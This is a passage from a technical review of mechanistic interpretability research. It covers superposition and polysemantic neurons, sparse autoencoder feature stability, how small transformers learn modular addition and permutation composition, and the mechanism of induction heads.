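$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has $D_i=1$. Each feature has 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the dimensionalities clustered at fractions like these. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses a similar measure and finds that many features get either a full dimension or none at all, depending on their importance. Elhage and colleagues themselves suspect that the neat shapes are partly peculiar to their toy model.

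Which features share space depends partly on how often they occur together. The toy networks represented features that tended to occur together in perpendicular directions if possible, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. Things that rarely appear together, like animal faces and car bodies, interfere least when they share space, which may be one reason polysemantic neurons look so strange to people.

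### From shared space to shared neurons

The hidden layer in this model has no nonlinear function, so its axes have no special meaning. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer. They gave the network ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. For each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Arrangement in the best network |
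|---|---|
| 50% or more | Every neuron carries one feature |
| 20% to 50% | Three neurons carry one feature each, and two share three features |
| About 15% | Two neurons carry one feature each, and three share five features |
| About 12% | One neuron carries one feature, and four share six features |
| 5% to 8% | Five neurons share eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

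Five neurons form ten pairs, one for each feature. Every neuron belongs to four of these pairs and so responds to four features. A complete description of one neuron would list four unrelated things, and one would still have to look at which other neuron is active to tell which of them is present on a given input. In the middle rows, the same layer contains both legible and polysemantic neurons, and the most important features have neurons of their own.

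This second model is flawed because the hidden ReLU doesn't help with the task, and the network bypasses it where possible. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, a task that requires the hidden ReLU, and superposition appeared there too.

### Two features on one neuron by accident

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that polysemantic neurons can also form in a layer with neurons to spare. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report by the same team, works through the mechanism in a network like the first toy model, but with at least as many neurons as features ($m\ge n$). Each training input contains exactly one feature, and the training objective includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the neurons' activations. Let $W_{ik}$ be the weight between feature $i$ and neuron $k$. As long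 as other features interfere little, its size changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt}=(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)\,|W_{ik}|-\lambda ,$$

leaving out constant factors. The first term increases large weights faster than small ones, while the penalty reduces all of them by the same amount. Weights above $\lambda/(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$ grow and the others shrink. This threshold rises as $W_i$ approaches length 1, and it eliminates one neuron after another until a single neuron represents the feature. Usually the winner is the neuron that had the largest weight for that feature at the start.

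Since the initial weights are random, two features have the same winner with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of pairs that collide is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, this is $32{,}640/4{,}096$, or about 8. The calculation is the same as in the birthday problem, where a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday even though most days of the year are no one's birthday.

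Only about half of these collisions produce a polysemantic neuron. If both features' weights on the shared neuron have the same sign, each feature triggers the other's output, and training reduces the weights until the neuron represents at most one of them. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, so the neuron can keep representing both. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about $n^2/4m$, which is 4 in the example. When the team trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the counts followed this trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

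| Neurons, for 256 features | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 127.5 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 31.9 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8.0 | 4 |
| 65,536 (beyond the range tested) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The result's main weakness is its training data. Two features with opposite signs on the same neuron cancel when both are present, so the arrangement survives only because no training input contains both. A reader of the report predicted that polysemantic neurons would mostly disappear if features occurred independently and often enough. The team agreed that the result depends on the features not occurring together, but argued that unrelated features rarely do in practice. They also acknowledged that penalties on activations are uncommon in real networks. The later paper finds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty.

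### Why the remedies differ

Adding neurons until there is one per feature removes polysemanticity caused by a shortage of neurons, but accidental polysemanticity persists in much wider layers. By the formula above, a layer with 10,000 features and 10,000 neurons would still have about 2,500 polysemantic neurons, and reducing the expected number to one would take 25 million neurons. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) contains a related proof for sparse autoencoders. If the dictionary has at least $n^2$ units with random initial weights, each of the $n$ features very probably has a unit that responds to it and to no other feature.

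Polysemanticity that arises by accident depends on the path training takes, so a small change to training may be enough to remove it. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests, but doesn't test, duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and training further. The copies might then separate through the symmetry breaking described earlier, with each taking one feature. Changing the initial weights can also help, as *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found with negative initial biases. Neither method would give every feature its own neuron when there are many times more features than neurons.

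Choosing a remedy requires knowing why a neuron responds to unrelated things, which can't be determined from its responses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a list of labelled neurons shows neither how many features a layer holds nor how their directions are arranged. To show that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, one has to recover that many features from its activations. It is not known whether most polysemantic neurons in real networks arise because layers have too few dimensions or by chance. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain them, because *Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) found patterns of interference that two small language models shared and that carried over to larger ones.

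### Describing the neurons of GPT-2

Language models contain both monosemantic neurons, which respond to one thing, and polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples of monosemantic neurons and of superposition in these models. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues had already counted an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model in 2020.

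OpenAI made the first attempt to describe a whole language model's neurons automatically. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model, and scored each explanation by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. In an accompanying post, OpenAI announced the release of explanations for all 307,200 neurons.

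OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of these explanations scored poorly, in a text republished by AI Singapore (2024). A low score may be due to the explainer or the neuron, and there is evidence for both. Human explanations were better than GPT-4's, and GPT-4's improved when it thought of possible counterexamples and revised them. But scores also rose when OpenAI trained the explained model with a different activation function, so the neurons themselves also affected the scores.

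*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether each GPT-2 XL neuron activates on all the text that refers to the concept in its explanation and on no other text, and whether changing the neuron's activation changes how the model handles that concept. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts named.

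One reason for low scores is that a single short summary can't cover several unrelated triggers. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activating passages into groups, describes each group, and revises the descriptions using measured activations. In three language models, these explanations predicted activations better than single summaries did. Even so, a neuron is harder to understand when describing it takes a list of separate conditions rather than a single phrase.

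Some neurons may only look polysemantic because of how researchers count concepts. A neuron that fires on the word "bank" will respond to passages about both money and rivers. A measure that treats these as different concepts would count the neuron as polysemantic, even though "the word bank" describes it exactly. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this confusion between words and concepts as a flaw in existing measures. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity arises because neurons repeatedly generalise from one pattern to related ones. If so, intermediate cases missing from a short list of examples may connect two triggers that seem unrelated.

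Measures based on strong activations also have problems. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the largest activations for each of two classes of film review, and found that more than 60% of the selected neurons were the same. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 30% on average, and a neuron that is strongly active on most English text would appear in both. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the neurons represent two unrelated concepts. The paper instead proposes assigning concepts to particular ranges of a neuron's activation, so that moderate and strong activations can have different descriptions.

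### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that reappear when training starts from different random weights, rather than starting with descriptions. They reasoned that such neurons would be more likely to have a clear meaning. They took five GPT2-medium models, trained on the same data from different random seeds, and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four.

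As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after mixing each layer's neurons using a random matrix, which is approximately a rotation. For each neuron, they subtracted the best correlation with these mixtures from the best correlation with real neurons, averaged the difference over the four models, and called the neuron universal if the average exceeded 0.5. They note that there is no principled basis for this threshold.

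In one GPT2-medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model. The search allowed for any reordering, so if these training runs had differed only in the order of their neurons, almost every neuron would have had a close match. The runs may still have learned many of the same features, but they distributed them over neurons differently.

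The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter, one fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and one is active in medical texts. Others are easier to describe by their effect on the output, such as one that lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which would mostly be years. Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of a detector for a single rare feature. In non-universal neurons, the input to the nonlinear function has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, as a sum of many small contributions would.

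However, a neuron can recur across models and still have more than one meaning. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations in the data influence which features share space, so separate runs could produce the same mixture. A neuron can also be easy to describe without recurring. If one model represents a feature with one neuron and another divides it between two, the correlations between their neurons may fall below the threshold even though all three have simple descriptions.

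*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training in five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of those present at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Ablating them significantly increased the model's loss. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, which may explain part of this increase.

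### Small groups of neurons that control a behaviour

Results like these led many researchers to study the directions that sparse autoencoders find instead of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are", using pairs of sentence openings, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. For each kind of sentence, they used 300 pairs to rank units by their estimated effect on the choice, and 40 other pairs to test the highest-ranked units.

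To test a group of units, researchers first replace every unit outside it with that unit's average activation, and check whether the model still scores the right verb form above the wrong one by the usual margin. Then they replace the units in the group instead, and check whether the margin disappears. With about 200 neurons, the results were nearly perfect on both checks, and the group was about as small as one made of sparse autoencoder features.

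Arora and colleagues got this result partly by measuring each neuron's activation before a weight matrix mixed it with the others. Earlier work had measured the layer's output after this mixing, in the residual stream, whose axes have little special status. The change made the group of neurons needed about 100 times smaller. They also used a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, which closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

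Small groups of neurons also mattered when the model had to work out which state a city is in before naming that state's capital. Some of these neurons represented the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

These results show that researchers can locate a computation in a few hundred neurons, but locating it doesn't explain what each neuron responds to. The verb sentences all follow a few templates and contain no chemistry, so if a neuron responds to both plural subjects and chemical formulas, it will look in this test as if it only detects plurals. A description based on the test would miss the neuron's response to chemical formulas in ordinary text.

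*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* (2026) provides more direct evidence about descriptions. It reports that in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model, concise descriptions of neurons predicted their strong activations. This is a better result than the GPT-2 explanations gave, but it covers only strong activations.

### Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

If a model has one true list of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations should find roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random initial weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across different initial weights. They saw the same problem in three language models and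 with several kinds of autoencoder. They conclude that the features an autoencoder finds are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

How many features recur depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. One common type of autoencoder uses a fixed number $k$ of directions for each activation vector. According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds at $k=64$ and about 56% at $k=128$, but almost none at $k=256$. More training data increased stability at the two lower settings, while at $k=256$ it stayed near zero.

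Even the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found is far above the share of universal neurons in GPT-2, but the two figures measure different things. Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders trained on the same network, while Gurnee and colleagues compared separately trained networks. The two studies also used different criteria for a match.

Unstable features are numerous but less important than stable ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface forms, such as particular strings of characters.

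Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features often lie in a subspace that recurs across runs. Suppose a model uses a plane of activation space to represent something that varies in two ways. One autoencoder might learn directions at 0 and 90 degrees in that plane, and another might learn directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Each direction in one dictionary then overlaps by at most 0.71 with any direction in the other, so the features look unstable even though both autoencoders found the same plane. In artificial data with known structure, autoencoders recovered subspaces like this but divided them differently in each run. A description of any one direction would then partly reflect the autoencoder's random starting point.

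*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* estimates which features are stable without training several autoencoders. It combines six statistics from a single run into a score. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the score ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time at $k=64$.

A feature can be stable across training runs and still mix several things. When two features often occur together, an autoencoder can use fewer directions by representing both with one. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows mathematically that such mixing follows from how often features occur together. Because the data and training objective that cause this mixing are the same in every run, separate autoencoders could well learn the same mixed direction.

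## Networks that learn modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 gives 2, because the hand passes 12 and starts again. A small network trained only on this task has so few possible inputs that researchers can test a description of the network on all of them, which isn't possible for language models that learn arithmetic as one skill among many.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 4 attention heads and 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes after 5. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%,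 a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

### The algorithm

The network places the numbers around several circles. With $P$ numbers, the circle with frequency $k$ puts number $a$ at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k=2\pi k/P$. On a 12-hour clock, frequency 1 puts neighbouring numbers 30 degrees apart, and frequency 5 puts them 150 degrees apart. For each frequency it uses, the network does the following:

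1. The embedding converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these to obtain the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as $\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
3. The output weights combine the results with $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$, which gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

This score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other, as long as $k$ and $P$ have no common factor. The network adds the scores from all its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

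For 5 + 9 on the clock, frequency 1 gives angles of 150 and 270 degrees. Their cosines are −0.87 and 0, and their sines are 0.5 and −1. The cosine of the summed angle is $(-0.87)(0)-(0.5)(-1)=0.5$, and its sine is $(0.5)(0)+(-0.87)(-1)=0.87$. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the position of 2.

| Answer $c$ | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
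| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The remaining answers score 0 or less. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.87, so a little noise could put a wrong answer first. With both frequencies, the correct answer scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 1. Combining frequencies matters more for larger moduli. Modulo 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but −0.99 at frequency 35.

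### Evidence for the algorithm

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in its outputs. When the researchers replaced the outputs with this sum, the loss on test pairs fell from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$, so the remaining 5% was mostly noise.

Ablations supported the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The output weights act on ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues discarded those ten directions and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

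Individual neurons also fit the description fairly well. For 433 of the 512, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in their activations. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could follow its development through training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the network's accuracy does not. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five final frequencies remain in the outputs, and it falls as the algorithm starts to work. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

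For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was therefore building the algorithm during this plateau. Test loss didn't drop suddenly until between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, removed what remained of the memorised solution.

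These measures can't forecast the jump, because computing them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

The review also describes an explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete under weight decay. Memorising more pairs takes larger weights, but the general algorithm's weights don't need to grow, so with enough data weight decay favours the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised at once, and those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 passes. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their networks didn't grok.

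Even with suitable data, grokking can be unreliable. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports training 500 small networks to add modulo 53, of which only 168 grokked. Studies that analyse only networks with perfect test accuracy leave out runs like the other 332, so they give little evidence of how often training produces a clean algorithm.

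### Which frequencies survive

Multiplying every number by 3 leaves the task unchanged, because if $a+b=c$ then $3a+3b=3c$. The same holds for any multiplier from 1 to 112, since 113 is prime. Relabelling the numbers in this way turns any frequency into any other, so none of the 56 distinct frequencies has a built-in advantage. The frequencies are interchangeable before training, just as the neurons are, and training breaks both symmetries. Five runs that differed only in their random seed ended with different frequencies:

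| Run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

All five networks used the same algorithm, and removing their own key frequencies made each of them worse than chance.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how a neuron comes to have one frequency. They studied a two-layer network with 512 neurons that adds modulo 23, where there are 11 frequencies. A neuron's random initial weights are a mixture of all 11. Each frequency has a strength and a phase $\phi$ (the position of the wave's peak) in the incoming weights, and another strength and phase $\psi$ in the outgoing weights. The frequency grows at a rate that depends on $\cos(2\phi-\psi)$, while training also moves the phases towards $\psi=2\phi$. A frequency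 that starts out strong, with $\psi$ close to $2\phi$, accelerates before the others and comes to dominate the neuron.

He and colleagues prove this for neurons that square their input and start with small weights. Under these conditions the neurons hardly influence one another early in training, so each neuron's initial weights determine its frequency. The neurons don't need to coordinate to cover all 11 frequencies, because 512 neurons distributed at random give each frequency about 47 neurons on average.

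The proof doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformers use so few frequencies. If each of the 512 neurons were independently assigned one of the 56 frequencies at random, they would almost certainly cover them all, yet each transformer used only three to five. One likely reason is that all the neurons take their input from the same embedding. A frequency that is weak in the embedding is weak for every neuron, and weight decay can remove it.

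In a run where the network grokked, He and colleagues found that each neuron carried several frequencies while the network was memorising. Weight decay later removed the weaker ones, so a description such as "a neuron of frequency 14" becomes accurate only some time after the network has fitted its training data.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks with similar architectures can do modular addition differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention always gives both inputs equal weight. The standard transformer used what the paper calls the clock algorithm, multiplying sines and cosines as Nanda and colleagues had found. The other transformer couldn't use attention to multiply, so it used the "pizza algorithm", which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on each circle.

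On the 12-hour clock, 5 and 9 are at 150 and 270 degrees, so their midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling 210 gives 420, which is the same direction as 60, the position of 2. Neurons can roughly double an angle because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value. The resulting score is

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

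The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other, so one circle can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues studied a network that added modulo 59 using six circles. A single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, while all six together gave 100%.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one of this network's main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's outputs. But the clock formula explained 75%, even though the network doesn't use the clock algorithm. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence for a description unless a rival description does clearly worse.

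Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention between these two extremes. Those with more attention tended to use the clock, though wider networks needed more attention before they did. But many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain. Their test for circles was strict, so some networks that failed it may still use a noisy version of a known algorithm. Even so, these figures make Nanda and colleagues' clean results look less typical.

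According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the original account of the pizza algorithm also did not explain how the neurons double the angle. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the neuron layer does this after computing its output for every input. The 2024 paper describes the layer as computing a numerical integral, with each neuron contributing one small piece.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one description for both clocks and pizzas. A neuron with frequency 15 modulo 59 is strongly active at roughly every fourth number, since $59/15\approx3.93$, so its activity approximately indicates the remainder after division by 4. Neurons with other frequencies indicate remainders after division by other numbers, and together these remainders identify the answer. This is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder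 Theorem, by which, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11.

The description fits the example neurons from both kinds of network, but it is less specific than the two it replaces. Unlike the pizza formula, it doesn't predict that a pizza network will give low scores to pairs of opposite numbers.

### A dispute over permutations

Two teams gave different accounts of how the same kind of network performs a related task. The network receives two permutations (rearrangements) of five objects and must output the permutation that results from applying one after the other. There are 120 permutations, and unlike in addition, the order of the two inputs can change the result.

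In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue that the network multiplies matrices. It represents permutation $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. It then scores each answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c=ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case.

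In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, 119 of the 128 neurons worked with one set of 4×4 matrices, and 7 only with whether each permutation was even or odd. Removing the product of the 4×4 matrices from the neurons' activations raised the loss from $2.4\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55. Across 50 random seeds, the networks learned different sets of matrices, and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks learn the same general algorithm but use different matrices to carry it out.

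*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated this set-up and reached very different conclusions. Before the ReLU, almost every neuron's input from each permutation took only a few distinct values. These values corresponded to cosets, equal-sized sets of permutations such as all those that move a given object to a given place.

For example, a neuron may test whether an object ends up in a target place. The first permutation moves the object to one of five places and adds that place's value, −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, to the neuron's input. The second permutation fills the target from one of the five places and adds that place's value with the sign reversed. The sum is zero exactly when the two places match, which means that the object reaches the target. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, and the object has not reached the target. If the neuron is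 silent, the sum is zero or negative, and a second neuron with opposite signs can distinguish these two cases. With tests for all 25 combinations of object and place, the network can identify any of the 120 permutations.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Any quantity that depends only on where a permutation sends one object is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of these 4×4 matrices. Neurons that work as Stander and colleagues describe will therefore appear to contain the matrices, and removing the matrices will disable those neurons. So Chughtai and colleagues' ablations show which information the network needs, but don't establish that it multiplies matrices.

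The details of the neurons fit the coset account better. Terms that depend on only one of the two permutations made up 77% of the variance in the 119 neurons, and the product of the matrices made up 11%. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm doesn't use the single-permutation terms directly to score answers, and removing them left the loss unchanged. The coset account predicts these terms, because each neuron adds one value from each permutation before the ReLU. It also explains why the inputs take so few values, which matrix multiplication alone doesn't predict. Stander and colleagues chose fully grokked networks because these often have cleaner circuits, but still found it very difficult to be confident in an interpretation.

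### What one neuron contributes

In modular addition, the role of a single neuron is also less clear than the algorithm. In the simplified network that He and colleagues analyse, a neuron with frequency $w$ and phase $\phi$ adds to the score of answer $c$ an amount proportional to

$$\bigl[\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi)\bigr]^2\cos(wc+2\phi).$$

The squared part is the neuron's activation, which is never negative. The inputs therefore affect only how strongly the neuron supports its preferred answer, and that answer is always the same. Three neurons of frequency 1 are enough to show how the correct answer emerges for 5 + 9 on the 12-hour clock:

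| Phase | Activation | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60° | 0 | 8 |
| 120° | 0.75 | 4 |

None of the neurons gives 2 its highest score, but when their contributions are added, answer 2 scores 0.75, answers 1 and 3 score 0.65, and answers 0 and 4 score 0.375. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which the neurons' errors cancel because their phases are evenly spread. The cancellation is imperfect even with all frequencies present, and the total has false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$, half as high as the true one. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the true peak is at 14 and the false ones are at 10 and 18.

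The algorithm can also keep working after large changes to the neurons. He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|x|$, $x^2$ and $x^4$, although these made every neuron respond differently to the same input. Accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with $x$ and $x^3$, because with these functions the neurons' contributions cancel when their phases are evenly spread.

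Attention heads can be misleading in the same way. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, two of the four heads together passed on a nearly constant amount of each input at all five frequencies, which strengthened the embedding for later use. Each looks like a frequency-42 head on its own, because its attention varied with the input at that frequency. But the two heads' variations were almost exactly opposite and what they copied was almost the same, so the variations nearly cancelled out.

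For most neurons in that network, a frequency and a few coefficients predict the activation well, so we can describe when each one activates. Its effect on the network's answer is harder to describe in isolation, because the answer it promotes most strongly is wrong for nearly every addition problem. The description that predicts the network's answers applies to whole groups of neurons with the same frequency, and to the combined output of those groups.

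## Induction heads and why they could be described cleanly

In the modular-addition networks, a short description predicts what a group of neurons computes, but not what one neuron contributes to the answer. One sentence can describe an induction head, which is a single unit in a language model trained on ordinary text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found these heads in small attention-only transformers and worked out from the weights how they operate, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

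### The mechanism on a four-token text

Suppose a text begins "Nora Quill met Nora", and each word is one token. "Quill" is a good guess for the next token. To make that guess, a head at the last position has to attend to "Quill", but the token "Quill" has nothing in common with the token "Nora". Transformers solve this with two heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the token just before and writes a record of that token into the residual stream:

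| Position | Token | Record from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora | None |
| 2 | Quill | Follows "Nora" |
| 3 | met | Follows "Quill" |
| 4 | Nora | Follows "met" |

The induction head is in a later layer. Like any attention head, it computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position so far, and attends most where the query and key match. Its query at position 4 encodes "Nora". Its keys encode the records rather than the tokens themselves, so the best match is position 2. The head then copies the token at position 2, which raises the score of "Quill" as the next token. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.

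The induction head can use the records only if an earlier layer has written them. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

None of these steps depends on which tokens are involved. The same two heads would complete a repeated sequence of random tokens, whereas a head that had only memorised that "Quill" often follows "Nora" would not.

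### Reading the two steps from the weights

An attention head's choice of where to attend is separate from what it copies, and each depends on its own product of weight matrices. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream vector at position $i$. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j ,$$

and if the head attends to position $j$, it adds $W_{OV}\,x_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The first matrix is the product of the query and key weights, and the second is the product of the output and value weights.

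Both matrices act on the residual stream, whose axes are hard to interpret, so Elhage and colleagues rewrite them in terms of tokens. The embedding $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding $W_U$ turns vectors into scores for the next token. The product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ is a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry shows how much attending to the column's token raises or lowers the score of the row's token. In a head that copies, the large positive entries should be on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same.

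With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches certain combinations of tokens without changing them otherwise. If an eigenvalue is positive, attending to such a combination promotes the same combination. For two tokens, compare

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

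Each token promotes itself most in the left matrix, which has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and promotes the other token most in the right matrix, which has eigenvalues 3 and −1. A large random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so one whose eigenvalues are almost all positive is unlikely to arise by chance.

Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that a head copies every token. The matrix with rows $(4,-3)$ and $(2,-1)$ has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its second diagonal entry is $-1$, so the second token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong but not conclusive evidence of copying.

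The matching step has a similar table. Since the keys come from the previous-token head, the relevant product is

$$W_E^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,W_E ,$$

where $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ belongs to the previous-token head. Its entry for tokens $a$ and $b$ is the score that a current token $a$ gives to a position that follows $b$. An induction head should give high scores when $a$ and $b$ are the same, so this table should also have positive eigenvalues.

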